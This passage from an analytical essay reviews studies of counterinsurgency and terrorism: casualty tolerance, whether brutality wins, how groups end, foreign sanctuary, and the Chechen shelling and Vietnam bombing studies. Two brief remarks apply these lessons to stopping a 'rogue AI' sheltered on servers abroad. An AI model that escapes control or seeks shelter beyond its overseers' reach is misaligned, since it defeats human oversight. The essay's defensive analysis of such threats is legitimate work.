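Wells (2016), in *Casualties, Regime Type and the Outcomes of Wars of Occupation*, studied only occupations, from 1800 to 2005, where democracies should be at the greatest disadvantage. He found that democracies were no more likely to lose than autocracies, but that they gave up after significantly fewer casualties. An autocracy in the same hopeless occupation may just lose more soldiers before it leaves. Political Violence at a Glance's *Why Democratic Occupiers Struggle* attributes the early exits to elections. Opposition politicians publicize the casualties and argue that the country's survival does not depend on the war, and leaders must then withdraw or risk losing office.

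According to *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025), a democracy's chance of winning appears to fall as a war goes on, although a selection effect could explain part of this. Balcells and Kalyvas found that irregular civil wars last significantly longer than other civil wars, so even a modest loss of patience could matter in them.

On balance, the evidence does not support a general rule that democracies lose to insurgents. It somewhat better fits the narrower claim that democratic publics tolerate smaller losses in optional wars. Finding no difference does not prove that none exists, because there are few wars to compare and a modest handicap could easily go undetected.

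A deeper problem with using these studies to judge restraint is that democracies are not always restrained. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, counted the civilians that states killed in wars with other states between 1900 and 2003. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000. In wars of attrition, in which each side tries to exhaust the other, they killed at least roughly as many civilians as autocracies did. These were wars between states, so the pattern may differ in counterinsurgency. But if democracy does not reliably make armies more restrained, we cannot learn much about how much restraint disadvantages an army by comparing democracies with dictatorships.

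### Does brutality lose wars?

*Paths to Victory*, published by RAND in 2013, instead classified what governments did in 71 insurgencies that began after the Second World War. Christopher Paul and his colleagues drew most of their conclusions from a core group of 59. Governments on the "iron fist" path, which concentrated on eliminating the insurgents, won 32 percent of the time. Those that addressed people's reasons for supporting the insurgents, or mixed the two approaches, won 73 percent of the time.

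Paul's team also found strong evidence against the idea that a government can simply crush an insurgency with escalating repression and collective punishment. Some governments, including Sri Lanka's, did win on the iron-fist path. Every winner, whichever path it took, reduced the insurgents' supply of resources such as recruits, weapons and money.

These figures don't prove that restraint wins, although they are often taken as proof. A government could fall into the "iron fist" category without breaking the law, if it relied on lawful raids and ignored every grievance. The researchers also graded the campaigns after they knew how the wars had ended, which could have made them more likely to see good practice in the winning campaigns.

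*"Draining the Sea"* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examines why governments become brutal, using data on wars from 1945 to 2000. Its title comes from Mao's comparison of guerrillas to fish that swim among the people. The paper defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong civilian support or posed a major military threat.

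Those are the wars that a government is most likely to lose whatever it does. Downes reached a similar view of wars between states in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), arguing that states attack civilians when they grow desperate to win or to save their own soldiers, or when they want to seize land and remove the people living on it. Arreguín-Toft also described barbarism as a temptation for strong states stuck in a costly war.

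Desperation alone could produce a gap about two-thirds as wide as RAND's. In a hypothetical set of 200 wars, governments win 80 of the 100 easy ones and 30 of the 100 hard ones, and brutality doesn't change the odds of winning in either group. If governments turn brutal in 10 of the easy wars and 60 of the hard ones, the brutal governments win 37 percent of their wars and the restrained ones 65 percent.

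The bias can also run in the opposite direction and make brutality look effective. An army usually has to conquer a territory before it can expel or exterminate the people there, so in such cases the success comes before the brutality. German troops, for example, had already beaten the Herero in battle when they drove them into the desert.

Balcells and Kalyvas find that irregular civil wars involve more violence against civilians than other civil wars, and that governments tend to win them. This simple correlation settles little about brutality, because it compares kinds of war and can't show whether the governments that killed more civilians were the ones that won. Someone defending brutality could still cite it, just as an opponent could cite RAND.

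So we can't tell from these statistics whether brutality causes defeat on average. But it is unlikely to bring victory reliably, since many governments that tried it lost anyway. A defender that abandoned its rules in a losing war might therefore gain nothing by doing so. To measure the effect of brutality, a researcher would need to study attacks on civilians whose timing and location had little to do with how the war was going. Lyall looked for such attacks in a study of Russian shelling in Chechnya.

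## Records of how terrorist and insurgent groups ended

Studies that compare whole wars leave out the hundreds of armed groups that were too small to fight a war. Some researchers therefore list the groups and record how each ended. Their lists distinguish groups that police broke up from groups that armies destroyed, so they offer some evidence of what a defender can achieve by ordinary lawful means.

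### How researchers record an ending

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) lists 648 groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. To be included, a group had to be separate from any government, have at least a loose command structure, and use terrorism. The study counted a group as ended when it dissolved or stopped using terrorism, even if all its members were alive and free.

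For each ending, they chose the one cause that seemed to matter most:

- *Policing*: police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members.
- *Military force*: soldiers captured or killed them.
- *Politics*: the group gave up terrorism and pursued its aims peacefully, with or without a settlement.
- *Victory*: the group got what it wanted, even if its violence had little to do with it. One example is an Armenian group that disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed.
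- *Splintering*: members left for other groups and kept using terrorism.

By 2006, 136 groups had splintered and 244 were still active. Jones and Libicki excluded both sets from their main percentages, which cover the other 268. The table also separates the groups that fought in an insurgency, counting only insurgencies with more than 1,000 deaths, including over 100 on each side.

| How the group ended | All groups (268) | Groups in an insurgency (38) | Other groups (230) |
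|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Policing | 40% | 5% | 46% |
| Victory | 10% | 26% | 7% |
| Military force | 7% | 21% | 5% |

The second column shows that police work does not beat military force against insurgents, who can usually outgun the police, although people often cite the first column as proof that it does in general. Police ended only two insurgent groups, while armies ended eight and ten groups won. Another 42 were still fighting in 2006. These figures count groups, whereas *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) covers whole insurgencies, in which several groups may fight together.

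These shares count only groups that ended, so they don't show how often each method succeeded. Suppose armies took the lead against 40 groups and ended 20, while police took the lead against 500 and ended 107. The armies would have succeeded half the time and the police about a fifth of the time, yet the first column would be unchanged. To compare the two methods, we would also need to know how often each one failed.

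Governments also use police and soldiers against different kinds of groups. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, which gives an army little to attack. Police did well against groups of up to 1,000 members but almost never ended a larger one. Groups of more than 10,000 won over a quarter of the time. This may be a reason to act while a group is small, but some groups probably grew large because the local police were already weak. Phillips (2016) reviewed ten statistical studies in *What explains the survival of terrorist groups?* and found that they repeatedly linked size with longer survival. Jones and Libicki pointed out that groups may instead grow large because they last longer and have more time to recruit.

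The "politics" category includes groups that never negotiated with anyone. One was a French group that carried out attacks in 2001 to protest against the war in Afghanistan and then stopped, and another bombed a Chrysler dealership in Germany in 1995. Their members may have turned to peaceful protest, as the coding assumes, but they may also have lost interest or feared arrest, so the 43 percent is not the share of groups that made peace.

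Leaving out splintered groups also raises the share attributed to policing, which is only 26 percent of all 404 groups that ended. Splintering was the most common outcome, at 34 percent. If police pressure caused some of the splits, the police broke up those groups without ending their members' terrorism.

Jones and Libicki found no correlation between how long a terrorist group lasted and how free its home country was. This bears directly on whether rules are a handicap, but as with the statistics on wars, a country's political freedom is only a rough guide to how much its police and soldiers hold back.

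### Why policing scores well

Police officers usually work in the same town for years, so they know who lives there and who has recently arrived. Their lasting presence also encourages residents to give them information, as Kalyvas's theory predicts.

Jones and Libicki describe how tribal leaders in Anbar province, in western Iraq, turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq in the autumn of 2006 and persuaded thousands of young men to join the police. The recruits had little training, but many had been insurgents themselves and knew who al-Qaeda's members were. An American lieutenant estimated that his own side could act on about 10 percent of its intelligence, compared with 90 percent of what the Iraqi police collected. Al-Qaeda responded to the recruitment by raising the share of its attacks aimed at police from at most 3 percent to between 25 and 30 percent by December.

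The police had help from American troops, who protected the tribal leaders. Jones and Libicki present Anbar as a case of military force, though they say the US military mostly played a background role. Another researcher could reasonably have counted it as policing. The group did not disappear, since its successor, Islamic State, captured the provincial capital in 2015.

Courts give the police further advantages. A conviction can remove someone from a group for years, and prosecutors do not have to prove terrorism if they can prove kidnapping or fraud. Courts can also reward members who inform on their group. In the 1980s Italy offered terrorists shorter sentences for information that would help dismantle their groups, and by 1989 it had 389 "repentants". Such an offer works only if prisoners believe the state will keep its word, and they can more easily believe a state that is known to follow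 its own rules.

Japan's campaign against the cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that ordinary law can achieve a lot but may be applied late. Japanese law protected religious bodies from official scrutiny and barred the police from preventive surveillance, and the cult stockpiled chemicals without attracting suspicion. Its members released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people. In March 1995 they released it in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 and injuring more than 5,000.

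Police raided 25 of the Aum cult's sites two days after its subway attack. By mid-1996 they had arrested more than 400 members, mostly on kidnapping or drug charges, and some leaders for trespassing, perjury or libel. Courts took away the cult's status as a religious corporation and declared it bankrupt. The government also considered applying to Aum a harsher law against subversive groups, but in 1997 an official commission refused because it saw too little evidence that the cult could attack again. Aum survived under another name and did not return to terrorism.

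Japan could act late without risking the state's survival because the cult, though its attacks were terrible, was too weak to fight the state. A defender that acts late against a rogue AI might not get another chance to stop it. The standard of proof is also hardest to meet before a group has attacked anyone, and evidence shown in court can expose the informers and methods that produced it.

### Cronin's six pathways

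Assigning one cause to each group makes counting possible but hides how causes combine. *How Terrorism Ends* (Cronin, 2009) relied more on history and described six ways terrorist campaigns end. The table gives an example of each.

| Pathway | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decapitation | The government captures or kills the leader | Shining Path in Peru, after police caught Abimael Guzmán in 1992 |
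| Negotiation | The group enters lawful politics | The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland |
| Success | The group achieves its aim | The Irgun, which fought British rule in Palestine |
| Failure | The group collapses from within or loses public support | Germany's Red Army Faction, which dissolved itself in 1998 |
| Repression | The state crushes the group by force | Narodnaya Volya in Russia, after it killed the tsar in 1881 |
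| Reorientation | The group moves into crime, insurgency or another form of violence | The FARC in Colombia, which turned to the drug trade |

Several of these groups could go in another row. The FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016, and Peru's army fought Shining Path for years before police found its leader. According to an article from CTC West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy, decapitation often goes together with repression or collapse from within, and no statistic can replace judgment about which past cases resemble the present one. That is fair, but a researcher who relies on judgment alone can easily pick the cases that suit an argument.

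Jones and Libicki's scheme has no category for failure, the pathway on which an unconstrained adversary does most of the damage to itself. Jones later studied 181 insurgencies since the Second World War. According to RAND's *New Book Provides a Timely Guide to Understanding Insurgency Warfare* (2016), a press release about the resulting book, insurgents were most likely to lose when they committed large-scale brutality against civilians and failed to secure outside support. Insurgents without rules may therefore lose the help they need. But as with governments, some may have become brutal because they were already losing.

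### Endings by negotiation

El Salvador's civil war lasted 12 years and killed about 75,000 people. The government's security forces shot demonstrators and suppressed dissent, but they could not defeat the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement. By the end of the 1980s neither side expected to win, and the Soviet Union was withdrawing support from the region's Marxist movements. The two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1992. The FMLN gave up its weapons and became a legal party, while the government reduced its army from 40,000 soldiers to 28,000 and agreed to police reforms. Eight years later the FMLN was the largest party in the national assembly.

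The agreement nearly failed to disarm the FMLN. United Nations observers had already certified that the group had handed over or destroyed its weapons when a secret arms store exploded in May 1993. The FMLN then told them about 114 more. Jones and Libicki cite the political scientist Barbara Walter's finding that peace talks in civil wars almost always succeeded if an outside party helped to enforce or verify the transition, and almost always failed otherwise. Outsiders may prefer to help where peace already looks likely, which would make their help seem more effective than it was. Still, a government has little reason to make concessions to an armed opponent if nobody can check whether the opponent has disarmed.

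Jones and Libicki argue that a settlement is more likely when a group's goals are narrow, because the government has less to lose by agreeing. This is plausible, but they apply it inconsistently. They list overthrowing a government as a narrow goal in one chapter and a broad one in another. They also describe the FMLN's aims as mostly about policy, such as democracy and land reform, but someone writing in 1981, when the FMLN was trying to seize power by force, might well have called those aims revolutionary.

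### Killing or capturing leaders

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, senior American officials believed that hunting down al-Qaeda's leaders would be "the silver bullet against terrorism", according to *No Silver Bullets*, an introduction to a set of reviews of the political scientist Jenna Jordan's work. The officials hoped that a group held together by a charismatic leader would fall apart without him.

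*Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (Jordan 2014) explained why many groups survive the loss of a leader. A bureaucratic group has fixed jobs and a clear line of succession, so someone else can take over. Older and larger groups are more likely to be bureaucratic. Local support also helps, because the community keeps providing money and recruits. Religious and separatist groups tend to have more of this support. Jordan concluded that the deaths of Osama bin Laden and other senior figures were unlikely to weaken al-Qaeda much.

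Two studies published in 2012 reached more favourable conclusions about targeting leaders. Patrick Johnston compared attempts on insurgent leaders that succeeded with attempts that failed. Governments choose whom to attack, but whether a bomb hits a leader or misses him by a few minutes is often a matter of luck, so the two sets of cases should be fairly similar. Johnston found that governments were more likely to win, and violence was more likely to fall, after a successful attempt. Luck does not explain every hit, however, and a government with better intelligence might both hit more leaders and win more wars. Bryan Price followed terrorist groups over time and found that those that had lost a leader were more likely to end, though the effect faded as groups aged.

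Jordan and Price therefore largely agree about old groups. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what they counted as success. A group might lose its leader in its tenth year, carry out half as many attacks from then on, and dissolve in its fifteenth year. Johnston would count the drop in violence as a success, and Price would count the group's end as one. Someone looking for a collapse soon after the leader's loss would count a failure. In her later book, Jordan treated decapitation as ineffective if it did not weaken the group or meaningfully reduce its ability to operate, according to a review from NDU Press (2023). That standard still requires a judgment about how much the group must weaken.

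The choice of cases can matter even more. Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* (2019) examined over a thousand instances in which governments targeted leaders, including those of Hamas, al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Durable groups lose many leaders because they last longer. Suppose that ten groups collapse after losing one leader each, while five others survive the loss of 20 leaders each. Decapitation would then have succeeded against two-thirds of the groups but in only 9 percent of the instances. Counting instances gives the most weight to the most durable groups.

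Price found no clear advantage in killing leaders over capturing them, which matters for a rule-bound defender. Guzmán's case suggests that capture can even work better. Peruvian police tracked him to a house in Lima and arrested him, and a year later he called for peace talks from prison, which divided his followers. Losing a leader may affect political groups differently from drug cartels, where it can set off a fight over the business.

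### Groups missing from the record

A group that planned one attack and then vanished may never appear in any of these lists. *Do 90 Percent of Terrorist Groups Last Less Than a Year?* (Phillips 2017) compares the eight largest datasets, which together cover 1968 to 2013. The share of groups that did not survive their first year ranged from 25 to 74 percent and averaged about 50 percent, below the 1992 estimate of perhaps 90 percent that scholars had repeated for years. Some of the variation between datasets presumably reflects how hard each research team looked for small groups.

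Jones and Libicki's list probably omits many small groups. The database they started from covered only international attacks until 1998, so it could easily have missed a small group that attacked only at home in the 1970s. It also drew on news reports, and reporters are more likely to cover a minor bombing in a rich country than in a poor one.

The missing groups could change the results a great deal. Suppose 132 groups are missing, which would bring the total to 400. If police had broken up every one, the share ended by policing would rise from 40 to 60 percent. If all of them had given up, it would fall to 27 percent. The studies of decapitation have a similar gap, because when police arrest a founder before the first attack, there is no group to count, and the data omit the police's greatest successes.

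The counts also leave out the eventual fate of groups that were still active when the researchers stopped counting. Jones and Libicki reported that no religious group had ended in victory since 1968, and they put al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government close to zero. The Taliban, who were still fighting at the time, took Kabul in 2021. Three years later, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, led the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government.

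## Sanctuary and foreign sponsors

The Taliban lost Afghanistan in a few weeks in 2001, but their leaders escaped across the border into Pakistan, where American troops could rarely follow. According to The North Texan, a university magazine, the political scientist Idean Salehyan studied civil wars since 1945 and found that a majority of rebel organizations had operated from sanctuaries in neighbouring countries.

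### What havens and sponsors provide

A group can have a haven or a sponsor without having both. Byman, Chalk and colleagues (2001), in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, reviewed 74 insurgencies from the 1990s and judged that state support had played a major part in 44 of them. They wrote that a haven gives a group a place to rest and train, keeps its leaders safe from capture, and lets its commanders choose when to attack. Kashmiri militants often stayed in Pakistan until the weather and the politics suited a raid. Nepal's Maoists used India as a base for organizing and raising money.

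A sponsor supplies what a group would otherwise have to buy, steal or do without. In the mid-1980s Libya gave the Provisional IRA hundreds of guns and more than 2,500 kilograms of the explosive Semtex. Sponsors can also argue a group's case at the United Nations and persuade other states not to help its enemy. Byman and colleagues ranked havens, money and diplomatic backing above weapons, because insurgents can usually buy or steal guns.

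Sponsors want control in return for their support. Rwanda and Uganda sent troops to help Laurent Kabila take power in the Congo, then tried to remove him when he stopped doing what they wanted.

A host may also help a group by leaving it alone. Byman (2005), in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, argued that a state's toleration often matters as much to a terrorist group as deliberate assistance, and that open sponsorship had become rarer since the Cold War. Russia's tolerance of ransomware crews is a recent example. Other hosts would like to expel a group but are too weak, as Lebanon was when Palestinian groups attacked Israel from its territory. Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, proposed sorting havens into types, partly because scholars disputed the official belief that terrorists find shelter mainly in weak states. Threats may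 persuade an unwilling host to act, but they can't give a weak host a working police force.

### Why borders restrain the lawful side more

Salehyan's *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict* explains that militants take advantage of international borders because recognized governments' soldiers and police have to respect them. A guerrilla who slips across a border risks arrest, but an army that crosses without permission is invading another country, which may fight back or call on its allies. The army also loses its sources of information, because someone else controls the far side and, as Kalyvas argued, civilians collaborate mainly with whoever is in control.

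A defender that ignored the rules on borders would still have much of this handicap, because crossing a border risks war. The Soviet army was brutal in Afghanistan, but it never invaded Pakistan to close the Afghan rebels' camps. Similarly, if a rogue AI were running on servers in an unfriendly country, a defender would need that country's consent or have to risk a conflict with it.

Refuges abroad can also make peace harder to reach. In *Transnational Rebels*, Salehyan expected external bases to make civil wars more likely to begin and to continue, and noted that governments have trouble monitoring rebels abroad. The FMLN, for example, kept an arms store in Nicaragua hidden from UN observers.

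### The record across 89 insurgencies

For *How Insurgencies End*, Connable and Libicki had researchers classify 89 insurgencies by outcome and by the help the insurgents received. The table is based on their counts and leaves out wars that had a mixed outcome or were unresolved when they wrote.

| What the insurgents had | Decided wars | Insurgents won |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctuary | 16 | 19% |
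| Sanctuary the host could not prevent | 6 | 50% |
| Sanctuary the host allowed | 32 | 63% |
| No outside support | 13 | 8% |
| Support from non-state groups only | 9 | 44% |
| State support that lasted | 22 | 86% |
| State support that ended | 10 | 20% |

The first three rows and the last four divide up the same 54 wars in two different ways.

RAND's summary of the study states that sanctuary improves insurgents' chances only if the host provides it voluntarily. But the study tested involuntary sanctuary on only six wars. Insurgents won three of them, which Connable and Libicki noted is about the average for all 54 wars, but is also more than twice the rate for insurgents with no sanctuary. Six wars are too few to show whether an unwilling host's territory helps.

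Connable and Libicki found that the lack of sanctuary had badly weakened nearly every urban insurgency they studied. Some insurgent theorists had thought fighters could manage without it. Carlos Marighella, a Brazilian who wrote a manual for urban guerrillas, wanted small, scattered groups with no fixed bases.

Terrorist groups may get less from a haven than insurgents do. Carter (2012), in *A blessing or a curse*, collected data on state sponsorship of terrorist groups and found that a sponsor's resources help a group to maintain itself. But if the sponsor also provides a safe haven, the state that the group is attacking is more likely to destroy it. One reason is that the host knows where the group is and can betray it to avoid punishment. A haven also gives the group's enemy a smaller area to search. These results don't necessarily contradict Connable and Libicki's, because a haven could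 help a large insurgency win a war while making a small group easier to find.

### Do sponsors make groups strong, or choose strong groups?

Of the decided wars in the table, insurgents won 19 of the 22 in which a state kept supporting them and two of the ten in which the support ended. In its summary, RAND describes this as one of the study's most statistically robust findings but warns that the findings are correlations.

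Sponsors may abandon insurgencies that are already losing. Suppose support made no difference, and 21 of the 32 insurgencies with a state sponsor were always going to win and the other 11 to lose. If sponsors gave up on eight of the losers and two of the winners, the figures would exactly match those that Connable and Libicki report. The length of the conflict could also explain part of the gap, because an insurgency that wins in three years gives its sponsor little opportunity to leave, while one that lasts 25 years may outlast several of the sponsor's governments.

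Success also attracts help. Byman and colleagues found that religious organizations and wealthy individuals tend to contribute once an insurgency is already viable. States sometimes have other motives. According to *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, funding and sheltering rebels is one of the most common ways for a state to fight its international enemies, and the rebels need only be a nuisance to serve that purpose.

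Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *The Enemy of My Enemy Deserves My Support*, treated sponsorship as a bargain in which a state must be willing to offer support and a group must be willing to accept the conditions. In a version of the study published in 2011, they found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to have foreign support. Sponsors gain little from backing very weak groups, and very strong groups have less need to accept a sponsor's conditions. If so, the bias could go in either direction, depending on whether we compare sponsored groups with weaker or stronger ones.

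A sponsor's commitment is even harder to judge fairly. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, received help from at least a dozen governments and still lost. Connable and Libicki blamed sponsors who never fully committed. But South African troops fought alongside UNITA for much of the 1980s, and if it had won, a researcher might well have cited those troops as proof of commitment.

The best evidence therefore comes from sponsors that left for reasons unrelated to how the war was going. One such sponsor was Yugoslavia.

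### The closing of the Greek border

Greece's communists began a new campaign to overthrow the government in 1945. Yugoslavia gave them arms, training and a refuge, and Albania helped on a smaller scale. In late 1947 the communists began to hold ground in the Greek mountains. The army drove them out of some of these bases in 1948, but they retreated across the border, regrouped and came back to set up new positions. The army made little progress that year, although it had American aid and was growing, from about 90,000 soldiers in 1946 to nearly 200,000 in 1949.

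In July 1949 the Yugoslav leader, Tito, closed the border with Greece. He had broken with the Soviet Union, and the Greek communists had sided with Moscow. Most of their supplies had come through Yugoslavia, and Albania could not replace it. The Greek Civil War was over by the end of the year.

The rebels were losing when Tito closed the border, but that wasn't his reason for closing it, which makes this case better evidence than most withdrawals. A respected new commander had improved the Greek army by early 1949, and the communists were on the defensive by early summer. They had also chosen to fight as regular infantry against a force about ten times as large. The closure probably hastened their defeat and made recovery much harder, but nobody can tell from this case whether they would have survived with the border open.

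### The Taliban in Pakistan

After 2001 the Taliban's leaders settled in the Pakistani city of Quetta and in the tribal areas along the border, and the Taliban kept this refuge for twenty years. By 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. When the Americans killed or captured a commander, the Taliban quickly replaced him.

Pakistan was officially an American ally, but it also wanted a friendly government in Kabul, largely because of its rivalry with India. Connable and Libicki cite media reports from 2009 that elements of the Pakistani government were still giving the Taliban money and supplies while Pakistani soldiers fought insurgents in the border region.

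The United States tried to change this by paying Pakistan billions of dollars in aid and, in 2018, by suspending most of its security assistance to the country. It also launched drone strikes, one of which killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in Pakistan in 2016, but the Taliban named his successor within days. American leverage was limited because the troops in Afghanistan depended on Pakistani roads for many of their supplies. After an American air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed those roads to NATO for about seven months.

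Pakistan did not always protect the Taliban leaders it sheltered. In 2010 it arrested the group's deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, who had reportedly been in contact with the Afghan government without Pakistan's approval. It released him in 2018, when American diplomats wanted him for peace talks. This fits Carter's view of havens, because the host could hand over or hold back the group's leaders to suit its own interests.

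Sanctuary alone doesn't explain why the Taliban won. They also had drug money and strong support among rural Pashtuns, and the Afghan army collapsed in 2021 as the United States was withdrawing its support. Connable and Libicki thought that losing Pakistan would have deprived the Taliban of their winter refuge, a main supply centre and their best recruiting grounds. They added that the loss would have had no effect unless somebody was also fighting the Taliban in southern and eastern Afghanistan, because otherwise the Taliban could have moved to Kandahar.

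In both wars, the host country's interests decided whether the insurgents kept their sanctuary. Tito closed his border because of a quarrel with Moscow. Two decades of American money and threats did not outweigh the value Pakistan saw in the Taliban. Pakistan now has reason to regret this. It accuses the Taliban government of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, an allied movement that attacks Pakistan from Afghan territory.

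### What defenders have tried

*Raids across the border* can kill fighters and destroy camps, but they can also start a larger war. Israel attacked the states that hosted Palestinian groups, and Byman and colleagues concluded that this cycle of raid and reprisal helped cause the wars of 1956 and 1967. Egypt fared even worse in North Yemen. It sent troops in 1962 to support a new republican government against royalist insurgents, and its aircraft also struck across the Saudi border. Saudi Arabia had refused the royalists' requests for military aid, but the attacks on its villages led it to start giving them money and political support in April 1963. The war soon reached a stalemate. Egypt also used poison gas in Yemen, so its poor result there cannot be blamed on following rules.

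Connable and Libicki doubted that raids would work in many of the wars they studied. For example, the United States could have denied al-Qaeda in Iraq its refuge in Syria only with an attack so large that it would have widened the war.

*Pressure on the host* has a better record where the host is weaker than the defender and has little at stake. Syria sheltered the PKK, a Kurdish group fighting Turkey, for almost two decades. In October 1998 Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened war, and Syria expelled the group's leader, Abdullah Öcalan. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya four months later. Byman and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the loss of Syrian support had played a major part in the PKK's collapse. That judgement came too early, because the group resumed its campaign in 2004 from a new refuge in the mountains of northern Iraq.

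Whether such threats are lawful depends on what the defender threatens to do. They work less well against a nuclear-armed host like Pakistan.

*Bargains with the sponsor* can work quickly. In March 1975, Iran was supporting a Kurdish rebellion in Iraq. Iraq agreed to share control of the Shatt al-Arab, a disputed waterway between the two countries, and Iran stopped its aid and closed the border. The rebellion collapsed within weeks. This may be stronger evidence than the Greek case that losing a sponsor can destroy a rebellion, because the collapse came so soon after the aid stopped. Such a bargain requires the defender to have something the sponsor values more than the rebellion, and it lasts only while both sides find it useful. Iraq renounced the agreement in 1980 and invaded Iran.

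Salehyan noted that some neighbours have policed a shared border together without a threat or payment of this kind. They usually need a common interest in getting rid of the group, which a state that uses rebels against its rival doesn't have.

*Border barriers* require no help from the host country. In a 2005 article subtitled "The Best Offense Is a Good Fence", the political scientist Paul Staniland argued that a government facing insurgents with a refuge abroad should concentrate on defending the border. Raids and threats against the host risk a wider war, and a weak host may be unable to comply anyway. His recommendation suits a rule-bound defender particularly well, because it can build and guard a fence on its own land without breaking international law.

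Barriers have stopped a good deal of infiltration, as the Morice Line did on Algeria's border with Tunisia. Between 1980 and 1987 Morocco built about 2,700 kilometres of sand walls in Western Sahara and guarded them with mines and a large army. The walls kept the Polisario Front, an independence movement based in Algeria, out of most of the territory. They did not end the dispute, and fighting resumed in 2020 after a ceasefire that had begun in 1991. India finished a fence along much of its front line in Kashmir in 2004 and reported far fewer infiltrators. But India and Pakistan had agreed to a ceasefire there in November 2003, so the fence may explain only part of the drop.

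A border barrier does not remove havens inside the country. Connable and Libicki judged that al-Qaeda in Iraq depended less on Syria than on its refuges within Anbar province, such as the city of Fallujah for much of 2004 and later the desert and farmland around the towns. Many of the province's insurgents were former soldiers who needed little training, and they took weapons from abandoned arms depots. A fence along the Syrian border would not have stopped them because they could build bombs in any garage.

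## Local data and field experiments on violence, aid and informing

Two villages in the same war usually face the same government, the same insurgents and the same foreign sponsors. If an army shells one of them and insurgent attacks there then fall, the drop has far fewer rival explanations than a difference between Algeria and Malaya would. Researchers can also compare thousands of villages or weeks within one war, and can often count attacks in the same place before and after an event.

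But armies choose their targets. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that American aircraft struck near hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as near hamlets under full government control. To avoid this selection effect, the best studies use cases in which shells or bombs fell almost at random.

Comparisons between villages can't measure an effect that reaches every village equally. If news of a massacre turns voters at home against the war, as Merom described, the government may withdraw from all the villages at once.

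### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near Chechen villages and towns between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people. Most of the shells came from a base at Shali, where gunners fired at irregular times, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous, a practice called "harassment and interdiction". The rest came from a base at Khankala, where soldiers fired them mainly while drunk or by accident.

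For each strike, Lyall paired the shelled village with a similar one that was not shelled in the same period. He matched them on ten features, including population, poverty, altitude, and the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. He then compared how the average number of attacks changed in the two groups.

| | Attacks in the 90 days before | Attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
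|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks also fell slightly in the matched villages, so part of the drop in the shelled villages would probably have happened anyway. Subtracting that part leaves a reduction of 0.51 attacks per village, or 24 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 40 percent.

Lyall suggested that villagers may have blamed the insurgents for provoking the shelling and pressed them to stop their attacks. He found no sign that the insurgents had moved to neighboring villages. Attacks fell by about 7 percent in villages near the shelled ones and by 6 percent in villages near those that weren't shelled.

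Lyall's study of Chechnya is the best evidence for Merom's claim that brutality can work, but it doesn't clearly fit his idea of a threshold beyond which fear outweighs anger. Attacks fell after strikes that killed or wounded someone, but Lyall found no clear link between the number of victims and later attacks, and the average strike killed fewer than two people. Russian violence may already have gone far past the threshold, since Russia had fought its way through the capital, and its forces and their Chechen allies had made thousands of people disappear.

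Some readers doubt that the shelling was random. A writer at Duck of Minerva, an academic blog on international relations, thought it was hard to call harassment fire random. Gunners who vary the timing may still choose where to aim. Lyall's matching helps with this problem, but it can't remove the influence of Russian intelligence reports he never saw.

The 90-day limit is a more serious problem, because ethnographic research in Chechen villages points to retaliation that came at least six months after random violence. Lyall did find that insurgents were most likely to make their first attack within two weeks of a strike, which suggests that a longer period would have changed little. He warned against drawing conclusions about the outcome of the war. He also could not say whether a gentler strategy would have reduced attacks further, because the Russians did not try one.

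### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher and his colleagues used two sets of American military records from 1969. For the first, advisers answered detailed questions about more than 10,000 hamlets, and a computer used their answers to rate each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full insurgent control. The second contained pilots' reports of where they had dropped their bombs. Kocher and his colleagues counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike fell within two kilometres of its centre.

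Among the hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Vietcong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. Bombed hamlets were also more likely to move towards Vietcong control at every other starting level of control.

The Vietcong might still have been stronger around the bombed hamlets in ways that the ratings missed. To address this, the researchers used the hamlets' July and August ratings as instruments, which are variables that affect bombing and affect the outcome only through it. They assumed that once the September rating was taken into account, the earlier ratings could affect the December rating only through bombing. On that assumption, bombing strengthened the insurgents.

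Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, thought the assumption unlikely to hold. For example, if the Vietcong had held one hamlet for months and entered another only in September, the first would probably be harder to recapture even if nobody bombed either.

Dell and Querubin found a better source of random variation in the rating system. The computer combined answers to 169 questions into scores between 1 and 5 and rounded them to whole numbers. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 ("somewhat secure"), while 4.5001 became a 5 ("very secure"). Military planners saw only a final whole number for each hamlet and used it when allocating air strikes. Two hamlets with almost identical conditions could therefore receive different ratings, and the one with the lower rating was more likely to be bombed.

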